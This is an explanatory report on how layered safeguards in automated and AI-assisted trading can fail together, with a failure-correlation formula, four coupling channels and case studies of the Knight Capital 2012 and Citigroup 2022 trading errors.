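# Safeguards in AI Trading Systems and How They Fail Together

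## Trading safeguards and what it means for them to fail together

Automated trading is the use of computer programs to buy and sell shares, bonds, currencies and other assets. A program determines what to trade, when, or at what price, and can send orders faster than a person could read them. An error may repeat thousands of times before anybody notices, so firms and exchanges use safeguards. A safeguard, or check, is any rule, program or person meant to stop, limit or flag a harmful order, position or market move.

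Any single check can miss something. The Senior Supervisors Group's *Algorithmic Trading Briefing Note* (2015), written by financial supervisors from ten countries and the European Union, recommends "defense-in-depth", a term from information security for multiple controls at multiple points in a process. Toomey's *Building Barricades* uses the "Swiss cheese" model of accident prevention, in which each barrier has holes and adding barriers reduces risk "so long as their weaknesses do not align in a common failure pattern". A firm may not know that the weaknesses of its checks align, because each check can still pass its own tests.

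### The path of one order

In a hypothetical case, a fund's trading program forecasts that a stock priced at $40 will rise. It should buy 50,000 shares, worth $2 million, but a bug adds a zero and it orders 500,000.

The order first goes through pre-trade controls, the checks that a firm applies before an order reaches the market. A size limit checks the quantity, and usually the quantity times the price. A price collar compares the order's price with a reference price, which is the price against which a check measures an order, a position or a market move (the last trade, for instance). Either control can be a hard block, which the trader cannot override, or a soft block, a warning that the trader can dismiss. The firm must also decide what happens when the reference price is missing. A control that fails closed blocks the order when it lacks the data it needs; otherwise the order goes through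 unchecked. In this case the size limit can catch the order if it is set below 500,000, but the collar cannot, because $40 is a reasonable price.

If the order passes, it goes to the execution software. Buying half a million shares at once would push the price up, so this software cuts the order into small ones of perhaps 500 shares and spreads them over the day and across exchanges. It uses current prices and volumes, and it often has a cap of its own, such as never making up more than a tenth of the trading in that share. The cap doesn't detect a mistaken order, but it slows the buying and gives people time to step in. A fault in the execution software arises after any check on the original order, and each of the thousand small orders looks harmless, so it matters where a firm puts its limits. *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry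 body for wholesale markets, gives an illustrative case in which the firm applies position, size and price limits after the execution algorithms have done their work.

Toomey argues that with basic pre-trade checks in place, an individual trade is unlikely to cause a large loss, and the greater threat is a continuous run of bad ones. Position limits guard against such a run by capping the total value, at current prices, of what the fund has bought so far, often including its open orders. A $10 million limit would stop our fund halfway through its $20 million mistake, even though each small order was fine on its own. The limit has to be checked during the day because, as the Senior Supervisors Group warned, a large unintended position can build up before end-of-day risk processes take effect.

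Live monitoring covers problems that the fixed limits do not. Staff, helped by automated alerts, watch order rates, profit and loss, rejected orders and the health of the machines. When monitoring flags a problem, somebody has to act on it. Toomey calls monitoring the last line of defence against hazards that nobody foresaw when designing the system or its automated checks. His company, Corvil, sells monitoring, so he has an interest in saying this, but the point is hard to dispute because a fixed limit covers only the errors that its designer thought of.

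The usual way to act is the kill switch, which cancels open orders and stops new ones from an algorithm, desk or firm. A person or an alarm has to trigger it, so it is only as quick as they are. Toomey notes that trading systems can fail safely by stopping altogether, which an aircraft's autopilot cannot always do. Eden Simmer, who heads global equity trading at the asset manager Pimco, says in The TRADE's *Human traders remain relevant in an AI-driven world, experts say* that in large volatility events "the first thing you do is you shut the machine off". But stopping does not undo completed trades, so our fund would still own whatever it had bought and might have to hold it overnight.

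Outside the firm, the exchange has price limits, which bar trades too far from a reference price, and trading halts, which pause trading under a set rule. Both respond to market prices. The exchange does not know what the fund meant to do, so slowly buying 500,000 shares at around $40 triggers neither safeguard. They take effect once the buying has moved the price a long way, and by then the mistake is already hurting other investors.

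The last safeguard is the clearing house, which stands between buyer and seller after the trade and demands margin, or collateral against possible losses. It sets margin using each member's positions, current prices and a model of how far prices might move. Margin can make a growing position too expensive to extend, and it protects everyone else if the buyer cannot pay, but it cannot prevent the bad purchase.

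The seven layers use far fewer than seven sources of information, because the price collar, the position limit, the profit-and-loss alert, the exchange's limits and the margin model all rely on recent market prices.

### Where AI is in use

"AI" in trading refers to two different kinds of system. A machine-learning execution tool might forecast trading volume for the next few minutes or pick the exchange where an order is most likely to fill. A person or a rule has already decided what to buy and how much, so a wrong forecast usually means a somewhat worse price. The second kind is an agent built on a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text that can read news, reason about trades and issue orders through software. This agent may choose the asset, the direction and the amount. If a customer asks it to cut her exposure to chip makers and it buys more of them, the order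 can be modest in size and sensibly priced. Size limits and price collars will pass it because they check an order's size and price and have no information about its purpose.

Execution tools are common in wholesale markets, but agents are rare. FMSB found that AI is mostly used in small modules of larger systems, where it forecasts prices, measures liquidity or chooses venues. Language models may turn news into a signal, but that signal is several steps away from any order. The practitioners FMSB consulted reported no fully autonomous trading and said that price collars, order-size limits and position limits sit outside the AI layer. FMSB based these findings on discussions with its own members and gives no counts. Those members have some stake in its view that existing controls are a sound basis for managing AI.

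However, surveys and reporting from the rest of the year mostly agree with it. InvestmentNews' *Most asset managers are using AI* reports on the consultancy Mercer's survey of 131 managers in February and March 2026. Of these, 55% used AI in the investment process for at least one strategy and another 27% were running pilots, but few gave it real autonomy. By late November, nearly half of surveyed capital-markets firms had generative AI in production, according to Lyudvig's (2026) *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited*, though that figure gives little indication of who places the orders. McCombs School of Business' *Keeping Humans in the Loop* describes hedge funds using language models to read, flag and draft, and Bridgewater's system requires a portfolio manager to approve any suggested trade.

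Many practitioners expect it to stay that way for some time. In *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026), traders said the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships would keep them in work for a while. WatersTechnology's *Adoption with caution* reports a consensus among institutions that fully autonomous behaviour is "nowhere near production-ready". Bond traders at a Boston summit put their obligations to clients ahead of scaling up, according to *Buy-side traders say AI’s promise is tempered by fiduciary responsibility* (Barnes, 2026). Traders have a stake in whether software can replace them, however, and some of their superiors are more open to the idea. One senior figure in *AI could shrink trader roles* wonders whether a firm might swap ten traders for eight agents, an AI engineer and one risk manager to supervise. In Cambridge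 Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), which covers all of finance, 81% of industry respondents expected agentic AI to be "meaningfully achieved" by 2030.

There is less evidence about AI in the checks themselves. FMSB saw no AI in the control layer, the limits and human oversight that stand between a model and the market, and did not expect AI to take over supervision soon. AI already does some checking further from the trade order. At the hedge fund Man Group, a language-model system picks out anomalies in data before they reach the signals used for trading, according to McCombs School of Business. A contributor to A-Team Insight, a trading-technology publisher, writes about new AI capabilities in surveillance.

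Retail brokers have gone further than the institutions. According to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026), the broker Public began rolling out agents on March 31, Robinhood opened share trading to customers' own agents on May 27, Coinbase followed on June 11 and SoFi later that month. At launch, Robinhood (2026) described a separate account holding only what the customer pays in, a phone notification for every trade and a button to disconnect the agent. Robinhood's current product page, *Put institutional power to work*, adds approval of each trade, on by default. It also says the company "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" third-party agents, and that customers are responsible for ensuring that an agent operates as intended. The orders still go through a broker, and US rules require brokers with market access to keep risk controls, but the customer now approves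 the trades, monitors the agent and operates the kill switch.

The sums are small so far. Robinhood's chief executive said on the October 27 earnings call that agent accounts held over $250 million (Chinese transcript in 金融界, *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会*, 2026). That is about 0.06% of the nearly $400 billion on the platform, although he said that use was accelerating. Alex Svanevik, who runs the analytics company Nansen, told Ang that trading crypto through agents would be the norm by 2028 (*Who's trading your crypto?*, 2026). FINRA, which oversees US brokers, has warned that agents may act without human approval or beyond what the user intended, as The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases* reports.

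### Measuring dependence

Joint failure means that two or more checks miss the same harmful event. To say how often that should happen, let pA be the share of harmful events that check A misses, and pB the share that check B misses. The checks are independent if learning that A missed an event tells you nothing about whether B missed it too. The chance that both miss is then simply pA times pB. For any two checks, independent or not, the chance is

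P(both miss) = pA·pB + ρ·√( pA(1 − pA) · pB(1 − pB) )

The failure correlation, ρ, measures how much two checks tend to fail on the same events, on a scale from −1 to 1. For independent checks, ρ is 0. The formula follows from the definition of correlation. If each check scores 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch, the joint miss rate is the average of the product of the two scores, which equals the product of their averages plus their covariance. The covariance is ρ times the product of the two standard deviations, and a 0-or-1 score with average p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)).

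Suppose two checks each miss 1% of bad orders. If they are independent, both miss 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 bad order in 10,000. A correlation of 0.3 adds 0.3 × 0.0099, or 0.00297, which raises the rate to about 31 in 10,000.

| Failure correlation | Bad orders that both miss, per 10,000 | Chance that B misses, given that A missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 2 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 11 | 11% |
| 0.3 | 31 | 31% |
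| 1 | 100 | 100% |

If two checks each miss 100 of 10,000 bad orders, a correlation of just 0.01 between their misses, which few people would bother to report, doubles the joint miss rate compared with independent checks. A single outage can raise the correlation to about 0.3. If 30 of each check's misses occur during an outage that disables both, and the other 70 are unrelated, the two checks will miss about 30.5 orders together, nearly all of them because of the outage. Such an outage is a common cause, which is a single fault or event that makes several checks fail.

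The correlation can mislead without the miss rates. If A misses 1% of bad orders and B misses 10%, the correlation cannot exceed about 0.30. That value may look moderate, but it means B misses every bad order that A misses, so adding B to A catches no more of them.

Averaging over calm and turbulent days can also hide how often the checks fail together. If both checks miss 0.5% of bad orders on calm days and 5.5% on turbulent ones, and a tenth of bad orders arrive on turbulent days, each still misses 1% overall. Even if their misses are independent within each kind of day, they both miss the same bad order 3.25 times in 10,000, more than three times the rate for checks that are independent overall. This is a real concern for AI, as CFA Institute's *The Self-Driving Portfolio* (2026) holds that AI systems are least reliable when markets are most stressed.

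When trading firms call a check independent, they usually mean who runs it or where it sits, not how its failures correlate with those of other checks. FMSB calls gateway controls independent because they sit outside the AI layer, and the Senior Supervisors Group refers to independent risk managers who can challenge a trading desk. The rules in force have their own versions of this separation. Such separation may well lower the failure correlation, but it doesn't guarantee a low one, because a price collar outside the AI layer can still take its prices from the same faulty feed as the AI.

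### Four coupling channels

A coupling channel is a route by which checks become dependent. There are four, and the examples that follow are invented.

Safeguards can fail together when they rely on the same input. For example, if a price feed freezes at $40 while the share price falls to $25, the collar will allow an order to buy at $40 because it checks orders against that feed. The loss alert will not go off, because it values the fund's existing shares from the same feed.

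Checks can also share a model or an assumption while reading separate data. For example, a firm might have one language model propose trades from company news and a second copy of the same model review them. When a company announces that it has "cut its loss forecast", the first copy mistakes the good news for bad and proposes a sale. The second copy reads the announcement independently, makes the same mistake and approves the sale. Shared models or assumptions can matter even when the trader and the reviewer belong to different firms. Finder reports that the members of Congress who wrote to the US Securities and Exchange Commission in June 2026 feared that agents trained on similar data would converge on the same trades.

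Safeguards can also fail together because they depend on the same system or person. Suppose a firm's alerts and kill switch both depend on one login service. If the service goes down, the supervisor gets no alert, and when a colleague phones to warn her, she can't log in to stop the program. A tired supervisor can do the same damage if several safeguards depend on her. This risk is clear when a retail customer approves, monitors and disconnects her own agent, or when one risk manager is in charge of eight agents.

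Feedback through the market can link checks at firms that have nothing else in common. Suppose a fund breaches its loss limit and sells heavily, and the share price drops from $40 to $34. Other firms have price collars that allow any order within 5% of the last trade. The collars move down with the price, so each new sale stays within the limit. By the afternoon, collars at several firms have allowed orders they would have blocked that morning, even though each firm's software has worked as designed.

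### Missing, badly set and dependent checks

When a bad order reaches the market, people tend to say that the safeguards failed, which can mean at least three different faults. In the earlier example of the order for 500,000 shares, suppose the firm has one sound check that misses 1% of such orders and wants to add a second.

The second check may be missing because nobody installed a size limit on that desk. In the formula, pB is then 1, the square-root term vanishes, and 100 bad orders in 10,000 get through. The check may instead be badly set. For example, a limit of a million shares might catch only half of the bad orders, in which case 50 in 10,000 get through even with no correlation. A dependent check may be well set and miss only 1% of bad orders by itself, but at a correlation of 0.3, both checks miss 31 in 10,000.

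Joint failure, in the strict sense, means that two working checks miss the same order for related reasons, so only dependent checks qualify. Two unconnected checks will also sometimes miss the same order by chance, at a rate of 1 in 10,000. A missing check needs to be installed, and a badly set one needs a new limit. When checks are dependent, tightening a limit may not help, and a third check that reads the same feed will probably fail along with the other two.

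Real incidents mix these faults, and it can be hard to tell them apart. Two limits that are both too high look like two badly set checks, but if one analyst copied both from the same out-of-date spreadsheet, they are also dependent. It helps to ask whether a single repair outside the checks would have made both of them work. Here, updating the spreadsheet before the analyst used it would have corrected both limits.

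## Knight Capital, 2012: checks placed ahead of the fault

In 2012 the broker Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On August 1, a software error cost it more than $460 million in about 45 minutes, even though it had order checks, position limits and a risk monitor. The fullest public record is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) penalised the firm. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

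### How 212 orders became four million trades

The error arose in SMARS, Knight's order router, which received "parent" orders from elsewhere in the firm and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges until it had filled each parent. SMARS still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg depended on a counter that added up the shares traded and stopped the child orders once the parent was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program, which disabled it for Power Peg. Nobody noticed because Knight did not retest the function.

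Seven years later, Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) retail-order programme that would start on August 1. It wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight began installing the code in stages on July 27, and a technician missed one of the eight SMARS servers. No second technician reviewed the work, and no written procedure required such a review.

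When the market opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because SMARS never received the information, recorded in another part of Knight's system, that the parent orders were full. Knight turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. It made about 19,000 trades for each customer order, at roughly 100 shares a trade.

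Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold short (sold without owning) another $3.15 billion. Finextra's *Knight Capital blames tech glitch for stock market chaos* reports that Knight put the loss at $440 million the day after the error. The SEC later gave a higher figure. On August 6 investors agreed to put in $400 million. Knight Capital Group (2012) said that without this money, the loss of confidence among its customers and trading partners would have threatened its ability to continue.

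### The checks on August 1

The earliest warning came at about 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened. Some retail orders for early trading had reached SMARS, and an internal system began e-mailing a group of staff, naming the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these e-mails before the opening. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff did not generally read them when they arrived. Nobody used them to diagnose the fault after the opening either.

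Three of Knight's systems checked orders for errors before they reached SMARS: the customer interface, the order management system and the system that filled customer orders inside the firm. The 212 orders were genuine, so they passed these checks. Knight had no adequate check at the router's exit, where it could have compared outgoing orders with incoming ones.

Knight also capped the price of each parent order, and therefore of its child orders, at 9.5% beyond the best available price when SMARS received it. The cap did not apply to orders that arrived before the opening and were meant for the opening auction, which included all 212. If it had applied, it might eventually have stopped some child orders in the 37 stocks that the SEC found had moved more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading. It would not have stopped any in stocks that moved less than 9.5%.

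Knight's systems put trades they could not match to an unfilled order into a holding account, the 33 Account, which had a $2 million limit. Knight had not linked the limit to order entry, so SMARS kept trading after the account exceeded it. The unwanted positions grew to $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit. At that morning's average pace, they would have reached the limit in under a second, and at a hundredth of that pace, in about a minute and a half.

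Senior staff noticed large positions building up in the 33 Account when the market opened. They were using PMON, Knight's main risk monitor, which displayed positions after the trades had happened. PMON generated no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure and did not display the limits, so staff had to know them. It also lagged when volume was high, which made its reports inaccurate. The account held positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from.

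The NYSE's chief executive said that the exchange had contacted Knight within minutes of the opening, according to Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced in *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown*. By the third minute, trading volume on the exchange was more than double its recent average, and it peaked at 9:58. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system, and SMARS kept trading while its technologists looked for the cause. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers. Power Peg was still on those servers, so incoming orders now activated it there too.

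Knight's staff made the problem worse by restoring the previous version of the program on seven servers while orders were still arriving with the flag. Automated rollback, which performs the same kind of restoration, is a common recommendation, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes it among the controls it recommends in response to the case. A safe rollback would have had to remove the flag as well, or disconnect the router first.

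The exchange's own safeguards responded to prices. Daily Maverick reported trading pauses in only five stocks, and the exchange cancelled trades in six, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Glitch prompts NYSE to cancel some trades in six firms’ shares* (2012). Mary Schapiro, then chair of the SEC, said the pauses and the rules on cancelling trades had helped limit the impact, according to the law firm CMS's *SEC* (2012). They may have helped other investors, but they did little for Knight. Financial Planning's *Schapiro* reports that, for stocks priced at $25 or less, exchanges cancelled a trade only if it was at least 10% away from a reference price. The clearest sign of the error was the number of orders, but Knight's price cap, the pauses and the cancellation rule all tested for unusual prices.

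The table sorts Knight's own checks by the kind of fault and gives the repair that each one needed.

| Check | Fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Second review of the installation | Missing | Require one |
| The 97 e-mails | Badly set | Send them to monitoring staff as alerts |
| Order checks ahead of SMARS | Dependent | Add a check after the router |
| Comparison of orders out with orders in | Missing | Build one |
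| 9.5% price cap | Badly set | Cover orders received before the opening |
| $2 million limit as a block on orders | Missing | Link the account to order entry |
| PMON | Badly set and dependent | Add alerts and limits, and capacity for heavy volume |

### Why more upstream checks would not have helped

The three sets of order checks tested orders before they reached the router, so they could not catch an error that began there. Giving each set different designers, suppliers and data would not have changed this, nor would adding a fourth set in the same place.

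Suppose, as a made-up example, that 1 in 100 order errors arises in the router and the rest arise earlier. Each upstream check misses all of the router errors and 1% of the earlier ones, independently of the other checks. Out of 10,000 errors, one upstream check misses 199, two together miss about 101, and three together miss about 100. Adding more upstream checks cannot bring the total below 100. The failure correlation between any two of them is about 0.5, even though they fail independently on the errors they were built to catch. If the firm instead pairs one upstream check with a check after the router that independently misses 1% of all errors, about 2 in 10,000 get past both.

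PMON was better placed, since it received the results of what SMARS had actually done, but the error it had to reveal also slowed it down. The millions of trades made its reports late and wrong while the firm was losing about $10 million a minute. PMON would have stayed accurate if the router fault had produced only a few dozen extra trades, with little at stake. Tests on ordinary days would therefore have overstated how well PMON worked in an emergency. A second monitor fed by the same trade reports might have fallen behind at the same time.

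It is harder to say how much harm the delay did, because the SEC does not give its length and senior staff had seen the positions at the opening anyway. The delay probably hid the scale of the problem more than its existence. The lack of a procedure for disconnecting SMARS may well have mattered more.

### Limits that might have contained the loss

Two months after the incident, the Chicago Fed's *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012) named four controls that "might have aided in containing the financial loss": a limit on the number of orders sent in a given time, a kill switch, a limit on positions during the day and a limit on losses. The study did not simulate the event to test this claim.

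The order-rate and position limits look the most promising, because they work regardless of why the router is trading. The loss limit is more doubtful, because Knight's own buying helped push prices up, and a limit that valued its shares at those prices might have registered only part of the loss until the buying stopped. A kill switch has to keep working when the trading system fails. The Regulatory Review's *Discussion of Securities Market “Kill Switch” Dominates SEC Roundtable* (2012) reports that, at an SEC roundtable that autumn, a representative of the investment firm Citadel suggested that exchanges provide an independent connection through which a firm could cancel its own orders. TD Ameritrade's technology chief warned that automated kill switches can malfunction like any other software.

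In the spring before the Knight incident, Clark and Ranjan (2012) described interviews with nine firms that trade with their own money in a Chicago Fed paper, *How Do Proprietary Trading Firms Control the Risks of High Speed Trading?* At one firm, an algorithm had a fault very similar to Knight's: it failed to log the confirmations of its orders and kept sending more sell orders. A separate risk platform detected the problem within seconds and shut down trading. At most of these firms, such platforms check everything that leaves the trading system before it goes to an exchange. Knight had no adequate check at that point. The outcomes were very different, but the comparison is only suggestive because the firm was describing its own success and gave no figures.

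Six of the nine firms, two of the four clearing brokers and every exchange in the wider study had experienced a runaway algorithm of their own or been affected by someone else's. At one firm, limits written into the algorithm did not constrain it. Another firm, while fixing one runaway algorithm, introduced the bug that caused the next. All nine firms limited order sizes and positions during the day, and eight stopped trading at some kind of loss limit, but none applied every check to every strategy, and most left some out to save time.

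The Chicago Fed found that some brokers relied entirely on the exchange's checks. One exchange said it could detect a runaway algorithm that moved prices sharply but not one that built up a position slowly. If a trading firm relies on its broker's checks and the broker relies on the exchange's, three firms may be responsible for an order that only the exchange actually checks.

### Absent or entangled?

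A reader could fairly object that the Knight case is about missing controls and has little to do with dependence between controls. Most of the SEC's charges concern things Knight lacked, and the SEC found that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the event. Much of the table does not meet the strict definition of joint failure, in which two working checks miss the same order for related reasons.

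The objection is largely right about what went wrong that morning, but it doesn't explain why so many of the gaps lay around the same router. Before the SEC's market access rule took effect in July 2011, Knight's staff reviewed the firm's controls. They mostly listed the existing ones and confirmed that each worked as intended, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Later reviews didn't consider this either. An assumption that the router would work properly may therefore have been a common cause of several missing checks, although the SEC does not put it that way. Daniel Hawke, who led the SEC unit that investigated Knight, said in the SEC (2013) press release that brokers must ask of each component "what would happen if the component malfunctions".

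Knight had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise, quoted prices from it that Monday and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the controls on that system and added an item to a checklist, but it did not ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. It knew how to build an automatic stop, because one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down when they passed a loss limit.

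The sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" offers a different reading. He argued that parts of tightly connected systems interact in ways nobody planned, and that added safety measures can create new interactions. Knight's failed repair fits this well. But Perrow thought good management could not prevent such accidents, whereas a second technician could have prevented Knight's. In *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*, Min and Borch (2022) draw on 189 interviews and fieldwork at a trading firm to apply Perrow's theory to automated markets as a whole. They argue that better practice within firms can help avoid collapses like Knight's.

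### What carries over to AI

Knight's software was conventional, and a simple test would have caught its error, since a router should never trade more shares than the parent order specifies. The same test works for a machine-learning execution tool, which also starts from an order of fixed size. It does not work for an agent that chooses its own quantities, because there is no parent order to compare with. That agent needs a cap on its total trading instead, and the total should be calculated from the broker's records so that the cap still works if the agent loses track of its trades.

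Many current agents lack even a basic limit of this kind. Wang and Saxena's *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (2026) examined 26 systems that use language models to trade options, which are contracts to buy or sell an asset at a set price. Of the 22 that could place orders, 10 enforced a pre-trade limit outside the model. At the broker tastytrade, an agent must do a trial run of each order before sending it. The same agent makes both requests, so the check confirms only that they match. If the agent misread the customer's instructions, both requests can contain the same mistake.

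*Type-Checked Compliance* (2026) proposes a stricter gateway for AI trading agents, which would use mathematical proof to reject any order over a stated limit. The gateway is correctly placed outside the model and after its decision. But Knight's trades averaged about 100 shares, so a limit on the size of each order would have let them through, however rigorous the proof. To stop a run of small orders, the gateway also needs an accurate running total of what the agent has already traded, like the one Power Peg lost in 2005.

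## Citigroup, 2022: one missing price weakened two checks

On May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London trading firm meant to sell $58 million of European shares but created a basket worth $444 billion. (A basket is a set of orders in different shares that a trader sends together.) The firm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader noticed and cancelled the rest, and it lost $48 million. Unlike Knight, which had no adequate check at the point where its error arose, Citigroup had checks at every stage. Several of them worked, but two others relied on the same missing price.

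Most public information about the incident comes from two notices, the UK Financial Conduct Authority's (FCA) *Final Notice* (2024) and the *Final Notice* (2024) of the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of large financial firms. The two regulators fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million. The firm did not dispute the FCA's findings, according to the FCA (2024) press release.

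### From $444 billion to $1.4 billion

A client had asked to sell futures contracts on a world share index. The trade would leave Citigroup exposed to a fall in share prices, so its trader planned to sell a basket of European shares as a hedge. One of the two tools for building the basket was unavailable, so the trader used the order-entry system, PTE, and picked a ready-made European index. Traders could enter the size in dollars in PTE's "Notional" field or in units of the index in its "Quantity" field. The trader meant to sell $58 million of shares but typed 58 million into "Quantity". Each unit was worth $7,684.40, so the basket came out more than 7,000 times too large, with orders in 349 stocks.

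The table follows the basket through Citigroup's systems. The regulators rounded their figures, so the amounts do not add up exactly.

| Check | What it did | Value left |
|---|---|---|
| Value field on the order screen | Displayed −58,000,000 | $444bn |
| Hard blocks on single orders ($2bn or 200m shares) | Cancelled 58 orders worth $248bn | $196bn |
| Soft blocks on single orders and on the basket | Gave warnings, which the trader overrode | $196bn |
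| Final confirmation window | Displayed about $196bn; the trader clicked "OK" | $196bn |
| Entry checks in the execution system | Refused 7 orders worth $7bn | $189bn |
| Alerts on orders above $25m | Sent 284 alerts, which nobody escalated | $189bn |
| Automatic suspensions during trading | Suspended 242 orders worth $163bn | $24.6bn |
| Second monitoring team | Sent an e-mail 20 minutes after the cancellation | None |
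| Trader, using a separate risk system | Cancelled the remaining orders | None, with $1.4bn sold |

The hard blocks, entry checks and suspensions removed about 94% of the basket's value, but the $24.6 billion still available to trade was more than 400 times what the trader had meant to sell. The execution algorithm probably did as much as any safeguard to limit the damage. It was spreading the orders over the whole day, so it had sold only a small part of them when the trader cancelled, 14 minutes after the selling began. Even so, an index of European shares fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes. The regulators say that the fall coincided with the selling, but they don't say that Citigroup caused it.

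Some of these checks were badly set. The $2 billion hard block applied to each stock separately, and the average order in the basket was worth about $1.3 billion. The limit for a single stock was 34 times the value of the whole basket the trader intended. Citigroup cut the limit to $250 million three days later.

Most of the suspensions appear to have come from a limit on how fast an order could generate messages, since the PRA counts 234 alerts of that type. This limit works without a price and resembles the order-rate limit that the Chicago Fed thought might have helped contain Knight's loss.

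### A price of minus one

Before sending the basket, the trader checked its size in one field, which multiplied the number of units by a benchmark price. By default, PTE took the index's previous-day closing price from an external data feed, but the feed was unavailable, so PTE used −1 instead. With 58,000,000 units, the field showed −58,000,000. The trader was expecting 58 million, and the minus sign may not have looked odd on a sale.

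Programmers often use −1 to mark a missing number, expecting a later step to recognise it. The regulators do not say whether the −1 got into PTE this way, but the next step used it as a real price, so the value field showed the quantity with a minus sign in front. The field therefore gave the trader no independent check on the number typed into "Quantity".

The value field could also have made a correct order look wrong. A $58 million basket contains about 7,500 units of the index. If the trader had used the "Notional" field and PTE had calculated the units from some other price, the value field would have shown about −7,500. A blank field would have been safer, because the trader would have had to look elsewhere for the order's value.

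The missing price also weakened a second check, a soft block on any basket worth more than $100 million. The block fired, but where the warning should have told the trader how large the basket was, it read, "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found." ("Wave notional" was Citigroup's term for the total value of a basket.) With a working feed, the warning could have shown a value more than 4,000 times the limit.

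Restoring the feed would have repaired both checks without changing either. They were therefore dependent by the test suggested earlier for telling dependent checks from badly set ones, and a shared input coupled them.

The missing price does not explain the whole failure. The trader could have cancelled the basket when the soft block fired. Other fields on the order screen showed the correct total, and the final confirmation window showed about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended sale. The trader saw that window and clicked "OK". Perhaps the trader read the later figures less carefully after seeing the expected number in the value field. The regulators do not say so, but if this happened, the first check's failure made the later checks more likely to fail even though their data were correct.

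### A window that traders often closed

The basket warning was at the bottom of a list of 711 warnings in a single pop-up window. The trader could see 18 at a time, so reading them all would have taken about 40 screens. Of the 711, 65 concerned hard blocks and the other 646 were soft. The window offered two choices, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all", and the trader could choose either without scrolling down. One click overrode all the soft warnings. They therefore count as one safeguard, because they all depended on the same decision by the same person.

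Trouble with market data may have weakened this check long before that morning. In November 2020 a trader on the same desk closed the same kind of pop-up on a $12.5 million basket, and the firm made a small loss. According to the PRA, the trader indicated that the pop-up appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. People who see a warning often, and usually for no good reason, tend to stop reading it. Nobody has shown that the trader in 2022 acted from habit. Citigroup's internal auditors had reported in August 2020 that nobody was monitoring whether traders' overrides in PTE were appropriate, so the firm was poorly placed to find out how common the habit was.

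In a February 2026 briefing, available from the Dutch regulator AFM, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) recommends requiring traders to take an active step to dismiss a soft block, such as re-entering the order's details. This would have slowed the trader down, but someone who believes that 58 million belongs in the "Quantity" field may well type it there twice. Asking for the basket's value in dollars and comparing the answer with the system's own figure would be more useful, provided that the system has a price.

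### One desk behind four safeguards

The execution system sent its 284 alerts within about six seconds of receiving the orders. They appeared on a screen that the Algorithmic Service Desk normally watched. That desk was short of staff, with one post vacant for a year. Because of scheduled leave, it had handed over to the Electronic Execution desk at 8:48 a.m., eight minutes before the trader sent the basket.

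The covering desk usually handled client orders and did not ordinarily monitor suspensions on Citigroup's own trades. When the market fell, clients began asking the desk what was happening. It called other trading desks and searched the newswires for the cause, while the alerts on its own monitoring screen all led back to one Citigroup trader. The error had created more work for the people who were supposed to catch it, much as the volume of Knight's trades slowed its risk monitor.

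Citigroup had set up a second team in 2018 to provide independent real-time monitoring. The team's own software received a selection of alerts from the trading systems and filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts. The remaining eight represented only a small part of the basket's value. At 9:31, the team e-mailed the Electronic Execution desk about the problem. It got no reply and followed up four hours later. The second team thus depended on the trading systems for information and on the first monitor's desk for a response. Removing the filter would have fixed the problem with the information, but the team would still have depended on that desk to respond.

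The same desk had also weakened one automatic check. The execution system suspended an order if the share price had moved too far since the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic was making markets volatile, the desk raised the limit from 5% to 15%, and nobody reviewed it for two years. On the day of the incident, the check suspended only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion. The FCA says that a 5% limit would have reduced the sales, and the PRA says it would have reduced them significantly, but neither estimates by how much. Even a 5% limit would not have prevented the first sales, because the check works only after the price has moved.

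That morning, one desk was watching the alerts, receiving the second team's warnings and deciding whether suspended orders could resume. The same desk had set the price-move limit two years earlier. An organisation chart would still have shown several safeguards and at least two monitoring teams.

May 2 was also a public holiday in the UK. The holiday probably contributed to the staff shortage, and the PRA notes that fewer people trade on such days, which makes prices easier to move. The holiday may also have contributed to the missing price, but the regulators do not explain why the feed was unavailable. If it did, it was a common cause of the data problem, the thin staffing and the sharp fall in prices.

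Citigroup's German trading firm also relied on the London firm's controls. BaFin (2024), the German regulator, fined the German firm about €13 million for lacking effective controls. It had outsourced its monitoring and management system for algorithmic trading to the London firm, according to Markets Media's *German regulator fines Citi for fat finger trades* (2024). Each company was legally responsible for its own controls.

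### Each system passed its own tests

Citigroup tested each control within its own system and never followed a trade through all of them. For example, it did not test what would happen further along if a trader mistakenly overrode the soft blocks. A full test with the price feed switched off might have revealed the faulty value field, the uninformative warning and the filtered alerts together.

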